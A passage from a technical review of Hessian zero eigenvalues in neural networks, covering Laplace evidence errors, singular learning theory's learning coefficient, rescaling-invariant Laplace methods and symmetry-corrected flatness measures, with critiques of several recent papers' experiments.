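| Exact integral | 0.168 | 1 |
| Gauss–Newton Laplace at $a=w=1$ | 0.260 | 1.55 |
| Full-Hessian Laplace at the peak | 0.184 | 1.10 |

So the Gauss–Newton formula overstates the evidence by about 55 percent, and using the full Hessian reduces the error to about 10 percent. At $n=100$ the ratios are already 1.53 and 1.09. More data don't remove either error, because both come from the shape of the posterior along the orbit, which the data never constrain.

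An error of 55 percent is small for one unit, but errors from separate units multiply. With 100 such units, each fitting its own output, the result from the Gauss–Newton formula would be too high by a factor of about $10^{19}$, and the result from the full-Hessian formula by a factor of about 9,000. The error cancels when comparing two networks with the same number of such units, but favours the larger network when their widths differ.

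The two-weight linear model $f(x)=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ has the same $G$ at $\theta=(1,1)$ as the ReLU unit when all its examples are $x=(1,1)$, $y=2$. With the same prior, the Gauss–Newton formula again gives $0.260/\sqrt n$ for large $n$, and this time it is correct. The linear model's exact fits form the straight line $\theta_1+\theta_2=2$, along which the prior density falls as a Gaussian of variance 1. The ReLU unit's exact fits form the hyperbola $aw=1$, which bends away from the origin, so the prior density falls faster along it. The correct evidence for the two models differs by 55 percent even though the prior, the parameter values and the eigenvalues of $G$ are the same.

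### What each zero costs as the data grow

In the Laplace formula, each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ lowers the log evidence by $\tfrac12\log(1+n\lambda_i/\alpha)$, which is about $\tfrac12\log n$ for large $n$ if $\lambda_i$ is positive and zero if $\lambda_i$ is zero. A data-induced zero eigenvalue therefore starts to lower the log evidence once the dataset includes inputs for which the model's output changes along that eigenvalue's direction, whereas a symmetry-induced one never does, whatever data is added.

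The table gives the total cost, $\tfrac12\log\det(I+nG)$, for the linear model and the ReLU unit with standard normal priors.

| Model and inputs | $n=100$ | $n=10^4$ | $n=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, every input $(1,1)$ | 2.65 | 4.95 | 7.25 |
| Linear, half $(1,1)$ and half $(1,0)$ | 3.94 | 8.52 | 13.12 |
| ReLU unit, half $x=1$ and half $x=2$ | 3.11 | 5.41 | 7.71 |

Increasing $n$ a hundredfold adds about 2.3 for each positive eigenvalue. Varying the inputs doubles the linear model's growth rate, but the ReLU unit still has only one growing term.

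Rare inputs delay this penalty. If only one example in a thousand is $(1,0)$, the linear model's smaller eigenvalue is about 0.0005, and its direction adds almost no penalty until $n$ reaches the low thousands. The penalty then grows at the usual rate. The same happens with a unit that responds to few images, so on a modest dataset many of its weights can add almost no penalty to the model evidence, even though a larger dataset would determine them.

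The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) ignores these distinctions and uses a penalty of $\tfrac p2\log n$ for every model with $p$ parameters. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) states that this penalty requires different parameters to give different distributions and the Hessian of the expected loss to be positive definite everywhere. The ReLU unit violates both conditions, and BIC's penalty for it grows twice as fast as it should.

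A diagonal approximation to $G$, which is common in large networks, introduces a similar error. At $a=w=1$, with every input equal to 1, keeping only the diagonal of $nG$ gives two eigenvalues of $n$. Neither is zero, so the complexity penalty grows as $\log n$ instead of $\tfrac12\log n$.

### Where the second-order formula fails

Redundant units can make the Laplace approximation wrong at every sample size. An example is the linear unit $f(x)=abx$ with target 0, inputs $\pm1$ and noise variance $\tfrac12$. Its negative log-likelihood exceeds the minimum by $na^2b^2$, whose Hessian at the origin is the zero matrix. With a standard normal prior, the Laplace formula there gives an evidence of 1 relative to an exact fit, so it applies no complexity penalty however large $n$ is.

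The true evidence falls as $n$ grows, because a random pair $(a,b)$ usually has a nonzero product. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, gives the exact integral. For this prior it is

$$Z=\frac{e^zK_0(z)}{2\sqrt{\pi n}},\qquad z=\frac1{8n}.$$

| $n$ | Exact cost, $-\log Z$ | Laplace at the origin | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.65 | 0 | 4.61 |
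| 10,000 | 3.44 | 0 | 9.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.40 | 0 | 13.82 |

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to handle such cases. It replaces the parameter count with the learning coefficient, usually written $\lambda$ but written $\Lambda$ below to keep it apart from the eigenvalues. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the region around a minimum where the expected loss exceeds its minimum by less than $\epsilon$. As Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain, for small $\epsilon$ this volume behaves as

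$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\Lambda}\Big(\log\frac1\epsilon\Big)^{m-1},$$

where $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. The log evidence then falls as $\Lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$, apart from a constant. If the Hessian has no zeros, $\Lambda=p/2$ and $m=1$, and the growth rate agrees with BIC.

For $a^2b^2$ we can find the volume by elementary integration. In the unit square, $a^2b^2<\epsilon$ means $ab<s$ with $s=\sqrt\epsilon$. The region has area

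$$s+\int_s^1\frac sa\,da=s\Big(1+\log\frac1s\Big)=\sqrt\epsilon\Big(1+\tfrac12\log\frac1\epsilon\Big).$$

The learning coefficient is therefore $\tfrac12$ with multiplicity 2, although the Hessian has rank 0. The logarithm appears because the two lines of exact fits, $a=0$ and $b=0$, cross.

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that $\Lambda$ equals half the Hessian's rank only when the loss is locally a sum of squares, as it is around the ReLU unit's orbit after a change of coordinates. In general, half the rank is a lower bound. For a smooth loss, each zero eigenvalue adds at most $\tfrac14$ to $\Lambda$. This is because a minimum can't have a nonzero cubic term along a null direction, so the loss rises no faster than the fourth power once the other parameters have adjusted. The function $a^2b^2$ reaches this upper bound.

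Where the directions contribute to the loss independently, we can calculate their costs separately. The integral of $e^{-n|v|^k}$ over $v$ is proportional to $n^{-1/k}$, so a direction along which the loss rises as the $k$-th power costs $\tfrac1k\log n$. Applied to earlier examples, this gives:

| Direction | How the expected loss changes | Cost for large $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | Constant along the orbit | 0 |
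| Trading outgoing weight between copies | Constant | 0 |
| Adding weight to a surplus unit in the quadratic network | Fourth power | $\tfrac14\log n$ |
| Tilting two ReLU copies apart | Third power | $\tfrac13\log n$ |
| A former data-induced null direction, once the data cover it | Square | $\tfrac12\log n$ |

The ReLU copies exceed the smooth bound because tilting them moves their kinks apart. In the quadratic network of Bocchi and colleagues, the three-unit student that matches a one-unit teacher has ten positive eigenvalues and 18 zeros from surplus width, as counted earlier. Its learning coefficient is therefore $\tfrac{10}2+\tfrac{18}4=9.5$, compared with 5 for half the rank and 15 for half the parameter count.

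The learning coefficient is computed from the expected loss, so it excludes zeros that come only from too few samples, but not zeros from narrow support. If the data source produces only inputs of the form $(x,x)$, the linear model's second direction adds nothing to the learning coefficient even with unlimited data, just as if a symmetry had produced the zero.

Computing the coefficient exactly is difficult because it generally requires finding new coordinates in which the loss is a product of powers. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give an algorithm that does this for any polynomial in two variables. They also found that the coefficient can fall as layers are added in networks with monomial activations that reuse the same weights in every layer. For larger models, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on the coefficient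 when the activation is analytic, which includes tanh but not ReLU.

### Laplace methods that allow for rescaling

Many practitioners choose the prior precision $\alpha$ by maximizing the Laplace evidence, which is called empirical Bayes. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that the chosen $\alpha$ depends on where training stopped on the rescaling orbit. For the single ReLU unit, the Gauss–Newton formula gives $\alpha \approx 1/(a^2+w^2)$ when $n$ is large, which is 0.5 at $a=w=1$ and 0.01 at $w=10$, $a=0.1$. Even with $\alpha$ chosen separately at each setting, the approximate evidence is about 50 times lower at the second than at the first.

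The exact evidence for this unit, $\alpha K_0(\alpha)/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, cannot have this problem because it integrates over the whole orbit. This evidence is largest at $\alpha\approx0.6$.

To fix this, Pal and Rai move each network to a standard point on its orbit before applying the Laplace formula. A parameter $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 sets the balance between each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Their norms are equal at $\gamma=\tfrac12$, and one of the norms is fixed at 1 when $\gamma$ is 0 or 1. Pal and Rai choose $\gamma$ by maximizing the evidence.

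They tested this on a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, by creating 20 random rescalings of one trained network, all of which computed the same function. The ordinary method selected precisions that differed by up to a factor of 4.1, its log evidence varied by 34,700, and some predicted class probabilities differed by 0.26. Nearly all this variation disappeared when they first moved each network to the standard point.

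Random rescaling is a severe test, though. When Pal and Rai retrained the network instead of rescaling it, the standard deviation of the log evidence was 884 rather than 8,900, and that of the squared weight norm was 4.7 rather than 1,016. This supports the earlier argument that networks trained in the same way end up at similar points on their orbits.

Ordinary training does not always end at a good point for the Laplace formula. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and not artificially rescaled, moving to the standard point reduced the calibration error from 0.248 to 0.130 and left accuracy essentially unchanged. The scale can also affect the choice of architecture. For two CIFAR-10 classifiers of widths 64 and 128, the corrected evidence favoured the narrower one by 12,400. Rescaling the narrower network strongly and the wider one only mildly reversed the ordinary method's choice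 in all 400 comparisons.

The correction removes the dependence on the starting point but doesn't integrate over the orbit. For the single ReLU unit, every value of $\gamma$ leads to $a=w=1$, where the Gauss–Newton formula is 55 percent too high for a standard normal prior. Redundancy-induced and data-induced zeros also remain in the matrix, and Pal and Rai say that they do not correct the behaviour at singular points.

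Normalization layers need a different correction. Multiplying normalized weights by $k>0$ preserves the function, so a smaller $k$ always lowers the weight penalty. Antorán and colleagues prove that the penalized loss then has no local minimum, so the Laplace formula has no peak to expand around. They instead linearize the network at the trained weights and find the minimum of the linearized model's loss, which does exist. They also give each group of normalized weights its own prior precision. Multiplying a group's weights by $k$ then divides its best precision by $k^2$ and leaves the predicted uncertainty unchanged.

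This fixes the uncertainty estimates, but the selected precision for normalized weights has little Bayesian meaning. Under a Gaussian prior with equal precision in every direction, all directions of a weight vector are equally likely whatever the precision, so if only the direction affects the network, the exact evidence cannot depend on the precision. Using one precision per layer also doesn't account for batch normalization allowing each unit's weights to be rescaled separately.

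*Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) closes that gap with a diagonal g-prior, which scales each weight's prior according to how strongly that weight affects the outputs. For the ReLU unit, the prior precision of $w$ is proportional to $a^2$ and that of $a$ to $w^2$, so both the penalty and the determinant are constant along the orbit. This scaling is undefined for a weight that affects no training output, so the method needs another rule for data-induced zeros, such as those from the weights of inactive units.

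### Sampling along null directions

Null directions cause a further problem when we use the Laplace approximation to make predictions. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, split the approximation's covariance into two parts. The data reduce the variance along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, but it keeps its prior value of $1/\alpha$ along null directions. Sampling weights from this Gaussian therefore produces large, straight steps along the kernel.

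For the ReLU unit at $a=w=1$ with $\alpha=1$, a step of signed length $s$ changes the weights to $1+s/\sqrt2$ and $1-s/\sqrt2$, and their product to $1-s^2/2$. Unlimited data determine the function perfectly, but the sampled networks still fit it badly. Their average output at $x=1$ is about 0.56 instead of 1, including samples in which the unit switches off.

Linearizing the network before making predictions avoids this error, because a linearized network does not change along null directions on the training inputs. Roy and colleagues also propose a random walk that recomputes $G$ at each step and moves only in directions that change the training outputs. They compared test accuracy on three image datasets:

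| Dataset | Sampled Laplace | Linearized Laplace | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

The ordinary method needed a strong prior to produce meaningful samples on CIFAR-10, and that prior explains its better result there. In a separate experiment, sampled Laplace underfitted less with more training data, which raised the rank of $G$ without changing the number of parameters.

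The random walk treats symmetry-induced and data-induced directions alike, because its kernel depends on the training inputs. Excluding rescaling directions loses nothing, but excluding a data-induced direction discards real uncertainty about inputs outside the training set. Roy and colleagues describe another random walk that moves only within the kernel and follows its curvature. It leaves predictions on the training inputs fixed but can change predictions on other inputs, as one would want for data-induced zeros.

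They also consider adding up the posterior probability of all parameter settings that give the same function, as in the orbit integral above, but call this impractical for neural networks.

### Estimating the learning coefficient in trained networks

Researchers usually estimate the learning coefficient by sampling parameters near a trained solution $\theta_0$. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls this neighbourhood and its posterior distribution a local Bayesian model. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave the coefficient unchanged, so it is the same at every point on a rescaling orbit.

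The common estimator, which Hitchcock and Hoogland also use, is

$$\hat\Lambda=n\beta\big(\mathbb E[L(\theta)]-L(\theta_0)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is typically $1/\log n$ and the average is over parameters drawn with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(\theta)-\gamma\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2/2}$. The term with $\gamma$ (unrelated to Pal and Rai's parameter) keeps the samples near $\theta_0$.

For a quadratic loss we can calculate this average. The variance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is $1/(n\beta\lambda_i+\gamma)$, which gives

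$$\hat\Lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},\qquad\tau=\frac{\gamma}{n\beta}.$$

An eigenvalue far above $\tau$ contributes $\tfrac12$, and one far below it contributes almost nothing, so the estimator counts nonzero eigenvalues with a soft cutoff at $\tau$. With 60,000 examples and $\gamma=100$, the cutoff is about 0.018. Because the cutoff applies to curvature, a finite-sample estimate can change along a rescaling orbit even though the coefficient does not.

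The estimator also uses the training loss, so a direction that is null only because there are too few examples contributes nothing to the estimate, just like a symmetry direction. The estimate is therefore affected by zeros caused by a shortage of samples, which the theoretical coefficient excludes.

Bushnaq and colleagues measure the coefficient at a finite loss scale $\epsilon$, so that nearly identical functions count as the same. In their example, $L(w)=c^2w^2+w^4$ with small $c$, the coefficient is $\tfrac14$ at larger loss scales, where the fourth power dominates, and $\tfrac12$ at very small scales. The two terms are equal at $w=c$, so the change occurs around $\epsilon=c^4$, not $c^{1/4}$ as written in the paper. Like Huang and colleagues, they also use the trained network's own outputs on the training data as targets. This prevents different functions with the same average loss from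 counting as equivalent, but data-induced zeros remain.

Sampling also introduces error. The loss of an $N$-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so with more than one layer its gradient grows faster than linearly, and the basic sampling algorithm can diverge. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested five practical samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, for which the exact coefficient is known. The most accurate was a version of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added noise) that adapts its step size to each parameter. No one has yet proved that it converges on such losses. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory*, the 2025 study of grokking and other phase transitions, also required tuning the sampler to get numerically stable estimates.

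Cai compared several estimators on five ReLU networks trained on MNIST. Some use the average loss of the samples, as above, and others use the variance of the loss. Under suitable conditions, the variance gives the same coefficient without a reference loss. Cai's own estimator subtracts the noise from evaluating the loss on small batches.

| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
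| Average loss above that of the trained network | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss above the lowest sampled loss | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected for batch noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The first entry is negative, so it can't be a learning coefficient. After one epoch the network is far from a minimum, and the samples drift toward lower loss. Cai shows that a linear loss, which has no curvature, lowers the estimate based on average loss and raises the one based on variance by the same amount.

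Even after 100 epochs, the estimates range from 91 to 559 for the same networks. Batch noise accounts for 59 percent of the uncorrected variance at that point. The corrected estimate rises between epochs 40 and 100 in 19 of 20 combinations of network and sampling radius. But the rise disappears when Cai removes the linear part of the loss, so it isn't good evidence that the number of null directions fell.

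Cai also tested the corrected estimator on the loss $a^2b^2$, where the coefficient is exactly $\tfrac12$. It gave 0.43, close to the 0.425 that numerical integration predicts for the same sampling radius and temperature. Most of the gap from $\tfrac12$ therefore comes from the double-logarithm term in the log evidence rather than from sampling error. That term's effect on the estimate shrinks only as one over a logarithm, so near such singular points even a perfect sampler would understate the coefficient at practical sample sizes.

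## Measuring flatness once the sources are separated

Researchers care about flatness mainly because many believe that flat minima generalize, meaning that the loss on new data is not much higher than the training loss. A zero eigenvalue is evidence of generalization only if its source is related to the loss on new data. Symmetry-induced zeros do not meet this condition, and most proposed corrections try to remove the effects of symmetry. Some corrected measures predict generalization better than the Hessian trace does, but the experiments do not rule out other explanations.

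### The argument that flat minima generalize

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) credits Hochreiter and Schmidhuber with formalizing the idea in 1997 in terms of description length. Where the loss rises slowly, we can round the parameters coarsely without spoiling the fit, so the network takes fewer bits to write down. A network with a short description has less room to memorize noise. In 2017 Keskar and colleagues added evidence from training that small batches led to flatter minima and better generalization than large ones.

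The argument has three premises:

1. At a flat minimum, the parameters need less precision.
2. A network that needs less precision has a smaller gap between training and test loss.
3. Training tends to end at such minima.

PAC-Bayes bounds give an exact version of the second premise. Before seeing the data, we choose a Gaussian prior over the parameters with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. After training, we draw random networks from a Gaussian centred at the trained parameters. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average test loss of these networks exceeds their average training loss by at most about $\sqrt{K/2n}$, with high probability. Here $K$ measures how much the second Gaussian differs from the first. A direction in which the second Gaussian has standard deviation $\sigma$ adds

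$$\frac12\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}-1-\log\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}\Big)$$

to $K$, apart from a term for how far training moved the parameters. Along a null direction we can keep $\sigma=\sigma_0$, which costs nothing. If a steep direction forces us down to $\sigma=0.01\,\sigma_0$, the cost is 4.1.

Symmetry-induced zeros reduce the effective number of parameters by the same amount at almost every solution of a given architecture. A ReLU network with 192 hidden units has 192 rescaling directions that leave the loss unchanged, whether it has learned to recognize digits or memorized random labels. These zeros help explain why the number of parameters overstates a network's complexity, but they give no reason to prefer one solution over another.

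Data-induced zeros are more misleading. With ten examples, the linear model with 100 standard Gaussian inputs has 90 zero eigenvalues. If each of the other ten directions adds 4.1 to $K$, the bound on the gap is about 1.4, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. With 1,000 examples, there are no zeros and $K$ is ten times larger, yet the bound falls to 0.45. The zeros lower $K$, but they come from having too few examples, and a small $n$ loosens the bound.

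We also can't use these zeros to choose between solutions on the same data. Under squared loss, a linear model has the same Hessian at every exact fit. If the true weights have squared length 100, the exact fit to ten examples with the shortest weight vector has an average squared error of 90 on new inputs. Adding a vector of length 100 along the null directions raises this error to about 10,000 without changing the Hessian.

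If a zero eigenvalue arises because the training data has narrow support, moving along its direction changes neither the training predictions nor the test predictions, provided the test inputs come from the same distribution. The network really does tolerate imprecision in that direction, but it may not for inputs from a different distribution.

Redundancy-induced zeros are the most likely to indicate a simple function. In the quadratic network with ten inputs and three hidden units, the Hessian has 10 positive eigenvalues if the target needs one unit and 27 if it needs three, so the simpler function requires precision in fewer parameter directions. The number of zeros is still poor evidence of simplicity, because unused units add to it. Counting the nonzero eigenvalues avoids that problem.

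### Taking the Hessian on the quotient

To remove the symmetry, we treat each orbit as a single point in a new space, called the quotient. At a given parameter setting, we split small parameter changes into those tangent to the orbit, called vertical, and a complementary set, called horizontal. We then choose a metric, a rule that assigns lengths and angles to these changes, that the symmetry transformations preserve. The quotient Hessian describes the curvature of the loss along horizontal directions, measured with this metric.

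Projecting out the vertical directions with the ordinary Euclidean metric is not enough. Consider one quadratic unit, $f(x)=a(wx)^2$, fitted exactly to $x=1$, $y=1$. Its output depends only on $Q=aw^2$, so it computes the same function at $a=w=1$ and at $a=\tfrac14$, $w=2$. The Hessian has one zero eigenvalue and one equal to

$$w^4+4a^2w^2,$$

which is 5 at the first setting and 17 at the second. Projection deletes the zero in both cases, but we still get two different curvatures for one function.

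A horizontal step of fixed Euclidean length changes $Q$ by different amounts at the two settings. We can instead measure relative changes by defining squared length as $(\delta a/a)^2+(\delta w/w)^2$. Multiplying $w$ by a constant and dividing $a$ by the square of that constant then leaves every length unchanged. If $M$ is the matrix of a metric, the curvatures at a critical point are the numbers $\mu$ that satisfy $Hv=\mu Mv$ for some nonzero $v$. For the quadratic unit, the nonzero curvature is $5Q^2$, which equals 5 everywhere on the orbit.

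Away from critical points, the quotient Hessian needs a further correction because the slope of the loss contributes to the second derivative along a curved path. The correction replaces straight lines with geodesics, the paths with no acceleration under the chosen metric.

An invariant metric gives all settings on an orbit the same curvature, but invariance alone doesn't determine how the curvatures of different functions compare. If we use $Q$ itself as the coordinate, with ordinary distances, every exact fit to an example with $x=1$ has curvature 1. With the relative metric, a unit fitted to the target 10 is 100 times as sharp as one fitted to the target 1. Both measures are invariant under the symmetry, but these two functions differ in sharpness only under the relative metric.

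### The quadratic network of Dong and Cheng

Dong and Cheng apply this construction to a network with several quadratic units,

$$f(x)=\sum_i a_i(w_i\cdot x)^2=x^\top Qx,\qquad Q=\sum_i a_iw_iw_i^\top.$$

Writing the loss in terms of the entries of $Q$ removes every parameter change that preserves the function, including any redundancy and the rotations between units that their list of symmetries omits. If the network has enough units to produce every symmetric matrix $Q$, any zero eigenvalues left in the new Hessian at an exact fit are data-induced.

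Dong and Cheng's general theory uses another metric, in which the length of a parameter change is the root-mean-square change it causes in the training outputs. Under squared loss, the matrix of this metric is $G$. The metric assigns zero length to vertical directions, so they use Euclidean orthogonality to pick the horizontal ones. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* uses the Euclidean metric for the same purpose in transformers with GELU units, where the Fisher–Rao metric also vanishes along symmetry directions.

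At an exact fit under squared loss, $H=G$, so Dong and Cheng's effective Hessian, which measures curvature relative to their metric, is the identity matrix for every such solution and can't be used to compare their flatness. The theory also covers only settings that are regular on the training data, which excludes redundancy-induced and data-induced zeros.

The experiments use the Hessian in the entries of $Q$ instead. In the first, Dong and Cheng trained a network to almost zero error on data from a quadratic teacher, then permuted and rescaled its units. Rescaling changed the ordinary Hessian spectrum, but the spectrum in $Q$ stayed the same to numerical precision. A different function would have given the same spectrum in $Q$, because squared loss is quadratic in $Q$ and its second derivatives depend only on the inputs. Dong and Cheng also state in a figure caption that the spectrum is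 invariant after Euclidean projection, but the values 5 and 17 for the single unit contradict this.

In the second experiment, they used a classification loss, whose curvature does vary with $Q$. They took a partly trained network, created nearby versions with the same or a slightly different $Q$, and measured how fast a short run of gradient descent reduced the loss. The trace, the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared eigenvalues) and the smallest positive eigenvalue of the Hessian in $Q$ tracked this speed more consistently than the condition number of the ordinary Hessian. Because the first three measure the size of eigenvalues and the condition number is a ratio, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of removing symmetry.

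Dong and Cheng found that networks with the same $Q$ learned at nearly the same speed, but they had rescaled the networks only mildly. The symmetry still affects training even when the loss is described without it. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the single quadratic unit's function changes at a rate proportional to $w^4+4a^2w^2$, so the unit learns 3.4 times as fast at $w=2$ as at $w=1$.

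The third experiment used fewer examples than $Q$ has independent entries, so many matrices fit the data. Rescaling one trained network changed its parameter norm but not the norms of $Q$. Training from different random starts led to matrices with clearly different singular values. None of the three experiments tested whether a flatter or simpler $Q$ predicts new data better.

### Fisher-metric sharpness becomes a count

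Another invariant measure combines the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which equals $G$ for the standard losses:

$$S=\operatorname{Tr}(F^{-1}H).$$

At a critical point, a change of coordinates with derivative $P$ transforms both matrices in the same way, with $F=P^\top F'P$ and $H=P^\top H'P$. So $F^{-1}H=P^{-1}(F'^{-1}H')P$, which has the same trace as $F'^{-1}H'$.

If $F$ has zero eigenvalues, its inverse doesn't exist, and the usual substitute is the pseudo-inverse $F^+$, which inverts only the nonzero ones. Since $H=F+R$,

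$$\operatorname{Tr}(F^+H)=\operatorname{rank}F+\operatorname{Tr}(F^+R).$$

At an exact fit under squared loss, $R=0$ and the measure equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues, because their sizes cancel. For the two-weight ReLU unit, it equals 1 everywhere on the orbit, however steep the valley. Any information beyond this count comes from the residual term.

Ahmed and colleagues do not discuss this. They assume that $F$ has no zero eigenvalues near any minimum, which rules out every network with a rescaling symmetry, including the ReLU network in their experiments. If $H=F$ also held, the sharpness would equal the number of parameters at every minimum.

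They also try to establish the third premise, that the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) favours flat minima. They derive a long-run distribution over parameters from a model of the noise, but this distribution solves their own balance equation only if $F$ is twice the identity matrix. As they acknowledge, the probability they assign to the region around a minimum depends only on $H$; they insert $F$ into the formula afterwards. The result is therefore not evidence that training tends to reach minima with low Fisher sharpness.

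The paper's generalization bound has a similar problem. The product of the sharpness and the smallest eigenvalue of $F$ appears in a denominator, so the bound becomes tighter as sharpness rises, although the paper concludes the opposite. A single zero eigenvalue of $F$ makes the bound infinite.

The experiments used estimates of only the diagonals of both matrices, with a small damping constant added to the Fisher entries before dividing. They covered a fully connected network trained on MNIST and a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using SGD with three batch sizes and averaging over three random seeds.

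| Data and batch size | Fisher sharpness | Trace of the Hessian | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 32 | 388 | 0.8 | 98.5% |
| MNIST, 128 | 12,285 | 24.6 | 98.1% |
| MNIST, 512 | 71,656 | 143.7 | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 | 128,412 | 299 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 128 | 386,247 | 826 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 512 | 802,797 | 1,659 | 76.6% |

On MNIST, lower sharpness goes with higher accuracy. But the Fisher sharpness is about 500 times the trace in every MNIST row, so both measures rank the networks in the same order. We would expect such a constant ratio if the damping constant were much larger than most of the Fisher entries. These results therefore don't support the paper's claim that Fisher sharpness tracks generalization where the Euclidean trace fails.

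The CIFAR-10 results are mixed. The middle batch size gave the best accuracy, and sharpness clearly failed to predict accuracy when the learning rate varied. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 cut sharpness from 386,314 to 95,287 but also cut accuracy from 80.7 to 60.9 percent. Ahmed and colleagues plausibly attribute this to training that had not converged, but that means low sharpness is reassuring only after a separate check for convergence.

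### Soft rank as a measure of flatness

Shoham and colleagues accept that the right measure of flatness is a count of eigenvalues. We can see why in linear regression with $p$ weights, $n$ examples and noise of variance 1. After fitting, the expected squared loss is $\tfrac12(1-p/n)$ on the training data and, when $n$ is much larger than $p$, about $\tfrac12(1+p/n)$ on new data. The gap is about $p/n$ and doesn't depend on the sizes of the nonzero eigenvalues.

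For a general model, statisticians have shown that $n$ times the expected gap approaches $\operatorname{Tr}(CH^{-1})$, where $C$ is the same gradient matrix as in the ratio $\operatorname{Tr}C/\operatorname{Tr}H$ discussed with the trace. Two conditions make $C$, $F$ and $H$ equal. The predicted probabilities must match the actual frequencies, which is called calibration, and the errors must be uncorrelated with the network's derivatives. With a weight-decay penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, the trace then becomes approximately the soft rank,

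$$\operatorname{rank}_\lambda(F)=\sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda},$$

where $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F$. Apart from a factor of one half, this is the soft count of nonzero eigenvalues that approximates the learning-coefficient estimate, with $\lambda$ as the cutoff.

Whether a flat minimum is preferable depends on the aim. Under the same conditions without weight decay, the expected squared error in the parameters is $\operatorname{Tr}(H^{-1})/n$ for large $n$, so someone who wants to recover the true parameters should prefer a sharp minimum. A zero eigenvalue then means that the data can't determine some combination of parameters. This is harmless for prediction if the model's output on new inputs doesn't depend on that combination.

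Soft rank correctly gives no weight to symmetry-induced zeros, but when computed on the training set, it also ignores zeros caused by too few examples. The formula for the gap uses the population matrix and assumes a large $n$, so it isn't guaranteed to hold in this case. Recomputing $F$ on fresh inputs, as in the attribution procedure, reveals the directions the training set missed and requires no labels.

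Shoham and colleagues tested the measure on two fully connected architectures and one convolutional one, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. They varied the weight decay, batch size, learning rate and training-set size, which ranged from 5,000 to 20,000. They computed Kendall's $\tau$ between each measure and the generalization gap. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of networks that both quantities put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

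| Measure, computed on training data | Kendall's $\tau$ with the gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Damped log-determinant | 0.82 |
| Soft rank, block approximation | 0.78 |
| Soft rank, diagonal only | 0.68 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.84 means that soft rank orders 92 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 64 percent for the trace and 54 percent for the largest eigenvalue. This is the strongest numerical evidence here for counting directions instead of adding up their curvature.

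Weight decay complicates the comparison because it differed between runs, and its value enters the soft rank and the log-determinant but not the trace or the largest eigenvalue. Stronger decay lowers the soft rank by definition and may also reduce the gap by keeping the weights small. Part of the high correlation could therefore come from differences in weight decay. Comparing only runs with equal decay, or using one fixed $\lambda$ throughout, would show how much the Hessian itself contributes. Differences in dataset and training-set size raise a similar concern because both can affect the gap directly.

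The measure is also known to be less reliable for overfitted models. When the model isn't calibrated, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by $\operatorname{Tr}C/\operatorname{Tr}F$, the ratio that can't be determined from training data for an overfitted classifier. When they looked at subsets of their networks ordered by this ratio, soft rank predicted the gap better where overfitting was weaker and calibration on test data was better.

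### Symmetry-corrected sharpness in transformers

Sharpness measures that allow for rescaling correlated fairly well with generalization in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found weak and inconsistent correlations in transformers. In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) attribute this to the invertible-matrix symmetries of attention. In a single attention head as wide as its layer, these symmetries make half of the parameters redundant.

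The earlier measure, adaptive sharpness, is the largest rise in loss when the relative changes in the weights have a combined size of at most $\rho$. It stays the same when we rescale individual weights, but it can change when we mix them with an invertible matrix. Suppose a query vector and a key vector are both $(1,1)$ and the output is their dot product, 2. Rotating both by 45 degrees turns each into $(\sqrt2,0)$ and leaves the dot product unchanged. For small $\rho$, relative changes can raise the output by up to $2\rho$ before the rotation and $2.83\rho$ after it. At an exact fit under squared loss, adaptive sharpness is therefore twice as high after the rotation, although the function is the same.

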